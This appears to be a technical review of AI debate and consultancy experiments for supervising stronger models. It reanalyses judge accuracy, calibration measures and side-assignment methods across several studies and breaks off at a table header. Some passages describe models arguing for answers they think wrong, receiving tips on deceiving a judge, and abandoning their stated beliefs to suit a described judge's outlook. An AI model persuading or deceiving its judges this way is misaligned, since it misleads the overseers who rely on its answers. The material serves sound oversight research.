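Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement about a topic, such as whether humans have achieved controlled nuclear fusion on Earth. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair on fusion, the true statement was that the Joint European Torus, an experimental reactor, had produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy, and the false one was that it had never sustained fusion. After three rounds of debate or consultancy, participants chose again. Nobody took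 part in more than one session.

When the split between true and false general beliefs was uneven, Carro and colleagues randomly dropped people from the larger side to restore the planned balance.

Here are the two main conditions, with the percentages converted to numbers of people:

| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 19 | 4 |
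| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 16 | 18 |

The gain with debate was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.028), but the small loss with consultancy was not. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves human accuracy and consultancy does not.

However, the debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group, and below the 50% that guessing would give. Judges with true general beliefs started at about the same level in both conditions (62% and 60%), but those with false general beliefs started at 20% in debate and 37.5% in consultancy. The groups were balanced on general beliefs but still differed in their initial answers to the specific questions.

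A group whose accuracy starts below 50% can improve without learning anything. If all 92 judges had ignored the debate and flipped a coin for their second answer, we would expect their accuracy to rise from 41.3% to 50%, which is more than half of the observed gain. The consultancy group's accuracy would have fallen slightly if its judges had done the same.

The individual changes of mind suggest that judges in the debate condition did better than guessing. Of the 54 who started wrong, 19 switched (35%), compared with only 4 of the 38 who started right (11%). If they had flipped coins, both rates would be about half. In consultancy, the rates were 41% and 44%, as we would expect if judges changed their minds without regard to the truth. This comparison depends much less on where each group started, and it is the best evidence in the experiment that debate helped people.

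The size of the gain is less certain. In two other conditions, people followed the same procedure as in the main debate condition, reading a debate and giving a second answer, before they discussed it with other people or with two language models. Both groups started at about 50% and gained 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 judges were right before the debate and 190 afterwards, a rise from 48% to 59%. Ten points is probably a better estimate of the effect than the sixteen points gained in the main condition.

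The average gain also depends on how many judges start with false beliefs. In the main condition, judges with false general beliefs gained 24 points and the others gained 9. If only a fifth of judges held the false belief, those gains would average 12 points. Judges who started with false beliefs still did worse than chance after the debate, at 44%.

Carro and colleagues had another group of 89 people answer a different question on the same topic after the debate, to see whether the correction carried over. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the one after, which was not significantly better than chance. Discussion between judges did not measurably improve accuracy. Combining the answers of three people who had read the same debate, weighted by confidence, gave the highest accuracy, raising it from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers assembled these groups afterwards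 from people in the other conditions, so this is a reanalysis of the same judgements, not a further replication.

### Debate against consultancy, directly

The claim that debate works but consultancy does not is based on a significant result for debate and a non-significant result for consultancy, which does not test whether the two differ. For human judges, Carro and colleagues report a direct comparison only between the two forms of debate, whose final accuracies were nearly identical.

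In a rough comparison based on the counts, debate judges were right 9 points more often than consultancy judges after the sessions. That is about 1.2 standard errors, so the difference could easily be chance. If we compare the changes in accuracy instead, debate leads by 19 points, or a little over two standard errors, but ten of those points come from the different starting levels. The results favour debate over consultancy but are not conclusive.

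The appendix does directly compare debate with consultancy for one model judge, Claude Sonnet 4. It was right 78.9% of the time after debate and 76.6% after consultancy, which is not a significant difference (*p* = 1.0). On these questions, the judge was more accurate before debate or consultancy than after either.

Results for the other model judges varied widely:

| Model judge | Before debate | After debate |
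|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. The paper's title contrasts people, who correct their judgements, with weaker models, which do not. But the five larger models were more accurate before any debate than people were after one. They probably knew many of the facts already, as Carro and colleagues point out, so they had little room to improve. That can't explain why the three small models got worse, since they had plenty of room to improve.

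To bring the models closer to the human starting point, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold a true or a false general belief. This lowered the five larger models' average accuracy before debate to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised accuracy by 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 for GPT-4o, both significant gains and close to the pooled human gain. The other three models changed little. Claude Sonnet 4's average combined opposite effects. Debate raised its accuracy from 91% to 93% when its assigned belief was true and lowered it from 13% to 8% when the belief was false. Consultancy lowered its accuracy from 92% to 75% with a true belief and raised it from 11% to 21% with a false one.

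These starting scores are hard to interpret, though. A model that gets 13% right because its instructions tell it to believe something false might have answered correctly without those instructions. When it later gives the right answer, the debate may have persuaded it, or it may just have stopped following them.

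## Measuring the judge's confidence

A correct verdict given with 51% confidence adds as much to accuracy as one given with 99%. A supervisor would treat the two verdicts differently, perhaps accepting the 99% one and asking someone else to check the other. Many experimenters therefore ask judges for a probability as well as a verdict.

A probability can also show that an argument changed the judge's confidence without changing the verdict, and it lets judges show that they are unsure. Michael and colleagues worried about questions on which both debaters' best arguments are too complicated to follow, and hoped the judge would stay near 50% on these instead of ending up confident and wrong. That only works if judges report their probabilities honestly and those probabilities roughly match how often the judges are right.

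### Scoring a probability

Write *p* for the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer. The logarithmic score is

log score = log₂ *p*

It is 0 for a judge who was certain of the right answer, −1 for a judge who said 50%, and minus infinity for one who was certain of the wrong answer. The unit is the bit. The Brier score is

Brier score = (1 − *p*)²

Lower is better here. A perfect score is 0, a judge who says 50% gets 0.25, and the worst possible score is 1. Experimenters average both scores over all verdicts.

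Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy directly. The experimenter sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, say 50–60%, 60–70% and so on, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

The log and Brier scores reward honest reporting. Suppose a judge privately believes that an answer has probability *q* of being right, and reports *r*. The judge's expected log score is *q* log₂ *r* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *r*), which is highest when *r* = *q*. The expected Brier score works out as

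(*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *r* = *q*. Statisticians call such rules strictly proper. A more obvious rule, paying the judge *r* points when the answer is right and 1 − *r* when it is wrong, fails this test. A judge who is 60% sure expects 0.52 points for saying 60% and 0.6 points for saying 100%, so exaggeration pays.

ECE offers no such incentive. A judge who flips a coin and always reports 50% has a calibration error of zero in the long run, and so does one who is right 84% of the time and always reports 84%. The table compares these judges with two overconfident ones.

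| Judge | Log score | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 84% of the time, always 84% sure | −0.63 | 0.134 | 0 |
| Right 84% of the time, always 90% sure | −0.66 | 0.138 | 0.06 |
| Right 84% of the time, always 99% sure | −1.08 | 0.157 | 0.15 |
| Flips a coin, always 50% sure | −1.00 | 0.250 | 0 |

The judge who is always 99% sure gets a worse log score than the coin flipper, despite being right far more often. Each mistake at 99% confidence loses 6.6 bits, and a correct verdict at 99% gains only 0.14 bits more than one at 90%. The 90% and 99% judges get nearly the same Brier score, because it penalizes a mistake by at most 1.

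The choice between them depends on how bad a confident mistake would be. The log score suits an experimenter who considers such a mistake disastrous, but a single verdict of 100% for the wrong answer makes the average infinite. Researchers avoid this by limiting the probabilities. Khan and colleagues let their human judges answer only between 5% and 95%, which would cap the penalty for a mistake at 4.3 bits. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), a study of language models as judges, uses a minimum probability of one in a million, which caps the penalty at about 20 bits. Different limits make average log scores hard to compare across studies.

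### What a better Brier score means

The expected Brier score has two parts. The first measures how far the judge's confidence is from the truth, and the second, *q*(1 − *q*), shrinks as the judge becomes more accurate. A protocol can therefore improve the Brier score by making judges more accurate, even if they are no better at knowing when they are wrong.

In the COVID-19 experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports a final Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where lower is better, and concludes that debate improves calibration. Accuracy was also higher after debate, at 70.1% against 60.0%. If judges had always reported their group's accuracy as their confidence, they would have scored 0.210 after debate and 0.240 after consultancy. The difference in accuracy therefore explains only about 0.03 of the 0.104 gap. The rest comes from how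 the judges used the confidence scale, so the paper's conclusion holds. However, answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges' score after consultancy and only slightly worse than their score after debate.

The same study also measured the average change in judges' confidence towards the truth. Judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 moved 15.3 points towards it after debate and 12.6 points away from it after consultancy. Judges with sceptical views moved towards it in both conditions, by 14.6 points after debate and 6.9 after consultancy. This measure detects changes that accuracy misses, but it has the same weakness as awarding judges *r* points. A judge who is right more than half the time can score higher by becoming more confident in every answer.

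### Information gained per round

Michael and colleagues used the log score as an incentive, and subtracted a charge for length:

judge's score = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue the session. The charge doesn't depend on the reported probabilities, so the rule is still strictly proper. The charge gave judges a reason to end the session once they expected to learn little more. At 90% confidence, another round pays for itself if it takes the judge to 92%. An undecided judge needs more, because the log score is flatter there: a move from 50% has to reach about 63%.

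The judges earned an hourly wage whatever their score, but a leaderboard ranked them by average score. Before they submitted a probability, the software showed them what they would score if each answer were correct.

Michael and colleagues also measured how much information a judge gained, calculated as log₂ of the ratio of the judge's final probability for the correct answer to the initial one. In the Pashkov debate, the judge's probability for the correct answer moved from 50% to 30%, then to 60%, then to 99%. These changes correspond to −0.74, +1.00 and +0.72 bits, a total gain of 0.99 bits over three rounds. The judge who heard the consultant ended at 40% for the correct answer and so lost 0.32 bits over eleven speeches.

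| Condition | Sessions | Accuracy | Rounds | Bits per round | Average score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

Only judges of human debates scored above −1, which is what a judge would get by stopping immediately and saying 50%. The penalty for length explains only part of the other three results, though Michael and colleagues attribute them to it. Adding back 0.05 for each round gives log scores of roughly −0.95 to −1.04 in those conditions, about the same as always saying 50%, even though the judges were right at least 74% of the time. A judge who was right 78% of the time and always said 78% would have scored −0.76. The actual judges scored lower because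 they were too confident in their wrong answers.

This also explains how GPT-4 debates could yield 0.00 bits per round with 78% accuracy. A judge who starts at 50% can gain at most one bit, but loses 5.6 bits by ending up 99% sure of the wrong answer, which cancels the gains from more than five perfect debates.

For the same reason, a few verdicts can change the average score a lot. If four of the judges in the 87 GPT-4 debates had been 99% sure of the right answer instead of the wrong one, the average score would have risen by 0.30, nearly matching the average for human debate, while accuracy would have risen by less than five percentage points.

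### Why calibration error comes out too high

Calibration error has a different problem with small samples. If a perfectly calibrated judge gives 17 verdicts at 75% confidence, the share it gets right can't be exactly 75%, and by chance it will often be 65% or 88%. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so chance deviations in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

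In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated data from a perfectly calibrated model, drew samples of 200 and sorted each sample into 15 bins of equal width. The measured calibration error was systematically large, although the true error was zero. They found that the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so the measure is least reliable for the best-calibrated judges.

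We can estimate how much noise raises the ECE in the study by Michael and colleagues. Confidence in a chosen answer runs from 50% to 100%, so their 10-point bins give five bins. If the verdicts were spread evenly over them, a perfectly calibrated judge would show an ECE of about 0.06 with the 154 verdicts in human debate, and 0.07 to 0.08 with the 76 to 96 verdicts in the other conditions. So a good part of human debate's ECE of 0.11 could be noise. The larger sample could account for human debate's ECE being up to 0.02 lower than in the other conditions, but it was 0.05 to 0.06 lower, so sample size probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

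Using fewer bins reduces the noise but can hide real errors. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at 91% confidence and gets 99 right, then gives another 100 at 99% confidence and gets 91 right. In a single bin from 90% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the measured error is zero. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of verdicts, which gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. They also propose using the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *V-ECE* (2026) instead estimates the judge's calibration curve on one set of data and measures the error on another, so that noise in the curve can't inflate the result.

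ECE also doesn't show whether a judge is overconfident or underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. A low ECE may only mean that the judge's probabilities rarely move far from 50%. When Michael and colleagues counted the probabilities from every turn instead of the final ones, GPT-4 debates had the lowest calibration error. They attributed this to the many judges who were still between 50% and 60%.

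Afrin and Shihab treat the Brier and log scores as their main measures and ECE as secondary, partly so that an uninformative judge can't look good by matching the average. That order also seems right for debate experiments, where a few hundred verdicts is a large sample.

### Selective accuracy

A supervisor who can send doubtful cases elsewhere may care less about calibration than about whether the confident verdicts are right. To measure this, the experimenter sets a confidence threshold, drops every verdict below it, and computes accuracy on the rest. The result is the selective accuracy, and the share of verdicts kept is the coverage.

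In the debates that Khan and colleagues showed to human judges as finished transcripts, about 88% of verdicts were right. Judges had at least 75% confidence in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right. They must therefore have been right on about 77% of the remaining verdicts, even though their confidence in each was below 75%.

Carro and colleagues found a larger rise in accuracy from a lower start. They pooled the people who judged a debate alone with those who went on to discuss one. Accuracy was 61.3% with every verdict included, 74.0% at a confidence threshold of 75, and 75.0% at a threshold of 85. The threshold of 85 kept 27.6% of the verdicts, or only about 60 people, so the standard error on the 75.0% is between five and six points. Verdicts below that threshold were right about 56% of the time, not much better than guessing.

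If a supervisor accepted only the judge's confident verdicts, 6% of them would be wrong in Khan and colleagues' experiment and 25% in Carro and colleagues'. Confidence helped predict accuracy in both experiments, but the supervisor would still need another way to settle the remaining questions, which are likely to be the hard ones. Michael and colleagues found less benefit. In human debates where the judge was at least 95% sure, accuracy was 88%, only four percentage points above the overall figure.

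Selective accuracy depends only on the order of the judge's confidences. A judge who says 99% when right and 95% when wrong is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 97% still separates the right verdicts from the wrong ones. The measure therefore suits Carro and colleagues' confidence scale, which ran from 0 for "not at all confident" to 100 for "extremely confident". Someone guessing between two statements might reasonably put 0 or 50 on such a scale, so treating the answers as probabilities and computing a Brier score would be risky. The order is also enough for some ways of combining several judges, such as taking the answer of the most confident one.

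The fairest way to compare protocols is at equal coverage. With equal thresholds, a protocol that makes judges less confident keeps fewer and easier questions, so it looks more accurate. Researchers should also choose the threshold in advance, or show the whole curve as Khan and colleagues do, because the best point on a curve from a small sample is partly due to luck.

### Underconfident people, overconfident models

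Khan and colleagues' human judges were underconfident in debates. The 5–95% limits explain some of this, because a judge who was certain could only say 95%, but they can't explain why verdicts below 75% confidence were right about 77% of the time. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the same transcripts, it was consistently overconfident. It was better calibrated on debates in which a person had asked questions, but Khan and colleagues suspect that the model was using hints in the person's comments.

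Human judges, like models, can be overconfident. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, people judging human debates were underconfident when their confidence was below 90% and overconfident when it was higher. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, especially when their confidence was above 80%.

The difficulty of the questions may account for much of this. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) reports that models are most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones, a strong hard–easy effect. The human results fit this pattern, since judges were underconfident where their accuracy was 88% and overconfident where it was 60% to 70%. If difficulty is the explanation, debate could improve calibration just by making the questions easier, without making judges better at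 noticing their own mistakes.

Results for model judges are similar. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models, without debates, on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses in which one is correct and the other subtly wrong. Most of the models were overconfident, with calibration errors from 12% for Qwen3-235B to 74% for Mistral-Nemo. For a model that is overconfident at every confidence level, accuracy plus calibration error equals average confidence. This sum is between 82% and 95% for 13 of the 14 models. So these models seem to have stated about 90% confidence regardless of their accuracy, and the more accurate ones looked better calibrated mainly because they were right more often.

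Newer models do better, at least when they answer questions themselves. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105, but five models did worse than random guessing. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, recent model, at 0.367. Larger models consistently beat smaller ones of the same generation, which is a problem for experiments with a capability asymmetry, because the judge is the weaker model.

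### Reading confidence from a model

Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence as a number, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues did. They can also ask for a verdict several times with some randomness and count how often the model gives its most common answer. If it picks A in eight of ten runs, its confidence is 80%.

A third method uses the scores that a model computes for each possible next word before choosing one. If the scores for "A" and "B" are *l*_A and *l*_B, the confidence in A is

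*e*^(*l*_A) / (*e*^(*l*_A) + *e*^(*l*_B))

If a judge's logit for answer A is 3 higher than its logit for answer B, its confidence in A is 95%. Khan and colleagues measured GPT-4-Turbo's confidence this way. They expected GPT-4-Base, which wasn't trained as an assistant, to be better calibrated, but it always chose answer A. In a quarter of cases, GPT-4-Turbo was more than 98% confident even though it changed its decision when the answers were swapped.

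These methods can give different results for the same model. For GPT-4o, Tian and colleagues found a calibration error of 39% with stated confidence, 45% with word scores and 47% with repeated questions. Researchers therefore need to report which method they used, and a difference of a few points between two judges means little if the methods differ. Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can instead train a small classifier on them to predict whether a judgement is correct. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains one to minimise the Brier score and reports better calibration than the other methods it tested.

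Experimenters can also correct an overconfident judge's probabilities afterwards. In temperature scaling, they convert each probability to log-odds, divide by a constant and convert back. They pick the constant that gives the best log score on questions with known answers. Dividing by 2, for example, turns 99% into 91% and 90% into 75%. The ranking of verdicts by confidence stays the same, so selective accuracy at a given coverage doesn't change.

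A correction fitted to one kind of question may not suit another. Afrin and Shihab tested this with 13 model judges, most of them small, on eight tasks including mathematics, programming and summarization. A correction fitted on one task and used on another did harm in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new task did harm in 9%. They also proved that no method can guarantee good calibration on a new task from unlabelled examples alone unless it makes assumptions about how the tasks are related. This is a serious limit for debate, because a supervisor would have no labelled answers on which to check the judge's calibration.

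## Who argues which side

When two copies of one model debate, it does not matter which copy defends which answer. The assignment of sides matters in consultancy, where the judge hears only one answer defended, and in cross-play, where one debater may be more skilled than the other. It also matters if the experimenter is studying what happens when a model defends the answer it believes.

### Random sides

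The simplest method is to flip a coin in each session to decide which answer the expert defends, as Michael and colleagues in effect did in their consultancies. This imitates a supervisor who has no idea which answer is right and can infer nothing from which one an expert defends.

Flipping a coin to assign sides rarely splits the sessions exactly in half. Over the 96 sessions with human consultants in that experiment, the honest share would typically be about five percentage points above or below half. Judges were about 28 points more accurate when the consultant was honest, so this imbalance would shift overall accuracy by about 1.4 points. It can also shift win rates in cross-play. Debater X in the earlier example wins 80% of its debates with the correct answer and 40% with the incorrect one, so its win rate would be 64% instead of 60% if it were assigned the correct answer in 60% of its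 debates.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that making the model right in half the sessions gives an experiment equal power to study cases where it is right and cases where it is wrong. With a consultant that was right nine times out of ten, an experimenter would need 500 sessions, rather than 100, to see it wrong 50 times.

### Both sides of every question

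Khan et al. and Kenton et al. (2024) ran each model consultancy twice with the answers swapped, so the results did not depend on which answer the consultant was randomly assigned.

Repeating a question with a different consultant works well with model judges, because they retain nothing from the first run. A person who has already judged the question can't judge it afresh, so in their human experiment Khan and colleagues used each story only once per judge and randomised the sides.

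Mirrored runs still leave the consultant wrong exactly half the time, which makes consultancy a weak baseline and debate look better by comparison.

### The same prompt for both debaters

In an assigned debate, the two debaters should get the same prompt except for the answer they have to defend. Khan and colleagues found that giving tips on deception only to the incorrect side led to concessions. Such tips reveal to the debater that its answer is wrong, even on a question it couldn't have answered itself. They could also give its arguments a distinctive style, which a person who judged many debates might learn to recognise. Either effect would raise judge accuracy for reasons unrelated to the truth being easier to defend.

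Separate prompts also require the experimenter to know the right answer before the debate starts, so they don't work on unlabeled questions. If the prompt changes along with the answer, swapping sides no longer isolates the effect of the answer.

In their 2025 study of debaters' beliefs, Carro and colleagues let one debater choose its position in some of the debates. That debater also spoke first, and its prompt included a tip on judging length and a request not to end with a summary. The opponent's prompt had neither, and the opponent could read the first speech before replying. Comparing chosen and assigned positions in these debates would therefore mix the effect of choosing with the effects of the prompt and the speaking order.

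### Letting the consultant choose

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the expert pick its own side. The expert chooses an answer and writes a justification, and a non-expert judge estimates the probability that the answer is right. Developers train the expert with that probability as its reward. On a new question, they accept whichever answer the expert picks.

*T* is the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after hearing the expert's best case for it, and *F* is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after hearing the expert's best case for that one. An expert that knows both numbers and wants the reward will argue for the correct answer whenever *T* is greater than *F*. It doesn't have to be honest to do this, because the correct answer is then more likely to earn it the reward.

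Roger argues that open consultancy can beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose *T* averages 0.55 and *F* averages 0.50, but both vary unpredictably from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. A judge who hears both arguments and picks the more convincing one is right only about 57% of the time. In open consultancy, the expert can't predict the variation, so its best policy is to defend the correct answer every time, and the result is always right.

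A researcher who replied to Roger disputed the example's assumption that an argument is as convincing alone as it is beside a rebuttal. The researcher argued that an expert could write plausible arguments both that √3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either one alone. In a debate, the judge would have to compare them. If the wrong argument is as convincing as the right one when heard alone, the reward in open consultancy no longer favours the truth. Roger agrees that debate will probably work better with very capable systems, but thinks it is unclear when and on which tasks this starts to matter.

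In experiments, open consultancy usually means something simpler. Kenton and colleagues, Recchia and colleagues, and Elasky and colleagues all left out the training and had a model defend the answer it already preferred. This imitates the ordinary use of a chatbot. It also makes the judge's accuracy depend heavily on the consultant's own. If the consultant is right in a share *s* of sessions, then

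*A* = *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *d*)

where *h* and *d* are, as before, the shares of right and wrong consultants whom the judge believes. With Michael and colleagues' human consultants, *h* was about 88% and 1 − *d* was 60%, which gives 74% when *s* is one half. If the consultants had been right 85% of the time and nothing else had changed, accuracy would have been 84%, the same as in their human debates. The judges would have been no better at spotting a wrong consultant, and could have scored 85% by agreeing every time.

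People may also behave differently when they know their adviser is usually right. Recchia and colleagues told 192 participants that GPT-4 was correct most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions used. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it freely, and the other half went straight to the questioning. Reading both arguments improved accuracy where the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants became more confident in the model's answers after doing research online, even when the answers were wrong. An experiment that assigns sides at random can't measure this kind of deference, because its judges have no good reason to trust the consultant.

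### Open debate

In open debate, one copy of the model (the protagonist) defends the answer the model chooses, and a second copy must defend the other answer. This setup imitates a system that answers a question while an opponent attacks the answer.

Kenton and colleagues, who introduced the format, inferred the model's choice of side from its answer when asked directly, rather than asking it to choose. They already had runs with both assignments for every question. For open consultancy, they kept the run in which the consultant's assigned answer matched its direct answer and discarded the other. For open debate, they labelled the debater with the matching answer as the protagonist. By this measure, the model, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text-only questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images.

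Judges followed a wrong consultant much more often than a wrong protagonist. The opponent also talked them out of some correct answers, so they did slightly worse in debate when the model was right. Because the model was usually right, each point lost on its right answers affects overall accuracy more than a point gained on its wrong ones. The table shows how many points debate must gain on the wrong answers to make up for each point it loses on the right ones.

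| Type of question | Model's choice correct | Gain needed per point lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 88% | 7.3 points |
| Nothing hidden, text only | 84% | 5.3 points |
| Nothing hidden, with images | 71% | 2.4 points |

On tasks where the text was hidden from judges, they were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, and weaker judges did better in consultancy.

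Someone who wants as many right answers as possible would therefore have little reason to prefer debate here. A developer who uses the verdicts as rewards might still prefer it, since a judge who accepts the model's wrong answers trains the model to repeat them. Kenton and colleagues consider this the more important test. Commenting on their results, Roger was not surprised that open consultancy fails when the consultant is mistaken, and described open consultancy as a way to extract a model's beliefs, not to catch its errors.

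Filtering old runs takes little work, but it limits what the results can show. A chatbot's user normally knows that the model is arguing for the answer it prefers. The judges didn't know this, so they may have deferred less than real users would. Labeling which side the model preferred also can't change any verdict in a debate between two copies of a model, so overall accuracy is the same in open debate as in assigned debate. The only new information is how accuracy differs between questions where the model's own answer was right and those where it was wrong.

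The filter is easy to get wrong. Kenton and colleagues at first selected runs using the judge's direct answers instead of the consultant's, and found the mistake after Roger questioned the results. With the correct filter, weak judges in open consultancy were about as accurate as the consultant's model answering alone.

Chosen and assigned runs also cover different questions. Judges rejected a wrong consultant's answer less often when the model had chosen that answer than when the experimenters had assigned it. The chosen runs are a subset of the assigned runs, with the same transcripts, so the act of choosing can't explain the difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions the model gets wrong are harder than average. Alternatively, the model may argue better for a wrong answer when it believes it. Comparing open debate with open consultancy avoids this problem, because both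 use the same model's answers to the same questions.

### A proposer and a critic

In open debate, one side may still have to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. Elasky and colleagues removed that requirement in their proposer–critic debates, where the proposer writes its own solution instead of picking from a pair of answers. The critic reads the solution and decides whether to agree or disagree before either side gives a speech, and neither can change position afterwards. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct.

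Having a proposer defend a solution against a critic resembles code review, and is close to how a developer might use debate to reward a model for its solutions. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the same proposer defends the same solution without a critic. Elasky and colleagues consider this a fairer comparison than one with assigned sides, because nobody forces the consultant to argue for something false. If debate does better than this baseline, the critic is probably the reason.

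However, the judge may never hear an objection to a wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 37.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles working alone. If a critic wrongly endorsed a third of those failures, the judge would hear both debaters defend a wrong answer on one puzzle in eight. An assigned debate always includes someone who attacks the wrong answer, so this format can make debate look worse. It can also make debate look better, because debaters that say what they believe don't test whether the judge could resist a capable liar. The mix of right and wrong solutions also depends on the proposer, so plain accuracy is hard to compare across models.

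### Whether models argue better for what they believe

A debate with assigned sides fairly tests the advantage of arguing for the truth only if a model argues about as well for an answer it rejects as for one it accepts. Carro and colleagues tested this in 2025 with four models: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

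Carro and colleagues asked each model every question five times and treated its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, leaving 145. The answers to these were stable, though a model could give a stable answer for reasons other than belief. The researchers call the method relatively weak.

Every pair of models then debated each question before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the simultaneous debates, each model argued for both positions. Skill made a large difference, with o3 winning between 61% and 80% of its debates against each of the others, but all four models had an advantage when they defended a position they believed. In consultancy, the result was the same whether the consultant chose its position or the experimenters assigned it, which suggests that the belief mattered more than the choice.

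Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The judge's own beliefs are another plausible explanation. In the simultaneous debates, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, and every model argued for both positions. If each verdict had been a coin flip, the position that won more often would have received about 58% of the verdicts on an average question. It received 84.5%, so the same position usually won, whichever model argued for it. The judge was also a language model and probably shared many of the debaters' moral views, so a model defending its own belief may often have been arguing for something the judge already accepted.

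GPT-5-chat gave higher quality ratings to arguments against a model's own beliefs, which supports the same conclusion. If those arguments were better and still lost more often, they probably didn't lose because they were argued badly. Questions on which the judge disagrees with the debater would be a better test.

The study also gives a reason to doubt that a model's direct answer shows which side it would choose in order to win. Before some sessions, Carro and colleagues described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief, and asked the model which position it wanted to defend. For example, a model that put duty above retribution might be told that the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. Models abandoned their beliefs much more often with such a description than without one (*p* < 0.0001 in both debate and consultancy). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash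 did so more often in consultancy, and the two OpenAI models more often in debate. The real judge did not have the outlook described and was only instructed to be objective.

### Random or chosen

Another researcher, who had run debate and consultancy experiments with even odds, defended them in a reply to Roger. The experiments were meant to compare methods of supervision, and the researcher did not expect anyone to use consultancy with a randomly assigned side in practice. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, which leaves little room for any method to improve the score. Knowing the model's answer reduces the information the judge lacks about which of two answers is right from one bit to 0.47 bits. Starting from 50% therefore makes a real difference between methods easier to detect.

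Roger also argued that open consultancy should be compared with a form of debate in which training influences which answer a debater picks. Roger accepted random consultancy as a baseline for people trying to make debate work, but recommended the strongest alternative to debate as the baseline for people asking how best to use an expert they don't trust.

Assigned and chosen sides seem to suit different questions. Assigning sides at random or mirroring them shows what an opponent adds when the judge has no other reason to favour either answer. It can't show whether a supervisor should hold debates at all, because a real supervisor could just accept the model's answer. Letting the model choose its side addresses that question, but, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object, the results depend on how current models behave, and future systems may be less truthful.

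Mirrored runs can also be used to estimate what would happen if the model chose. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest calculating the probability *q* that a model argues for the true answer from its agent score difference (ASD):

*q* = *e*^(ASD/β) / (1 + *e*^(ASD/β))

The larger the constant β, the more weakly the model responds to its incentives. With an ASD of 0.29, as in the earlier example, the model argues for the truth 57% of the time if β = 1 and 95% of the time if β = 0.1. A very large β gives 50%, the same as random assignment. An experimenter can then weight the judge's scores on the two sides by *q* and 1 − *q*, without assuming that the model is wrong half the time or as often as today's models. This weighting leaves out the effect of the judge knowing which answer the model prefers. Measuring that effect requires separate sessions in which the judge knows, as in Recchia and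 colleagues' experiments.

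## Scoring verdicts on a single proposed answer

When a model proposes its own answers and most of them are right, a judge can reach high accuracy by approving every one. Experimenters who let the model choose its answer therefore need measures that give no credit for automatic approval.

### Four kinds of verdict

A confusion matrix counts the judge's verdicts by what the judge decided and whether the answer was correct.

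| | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
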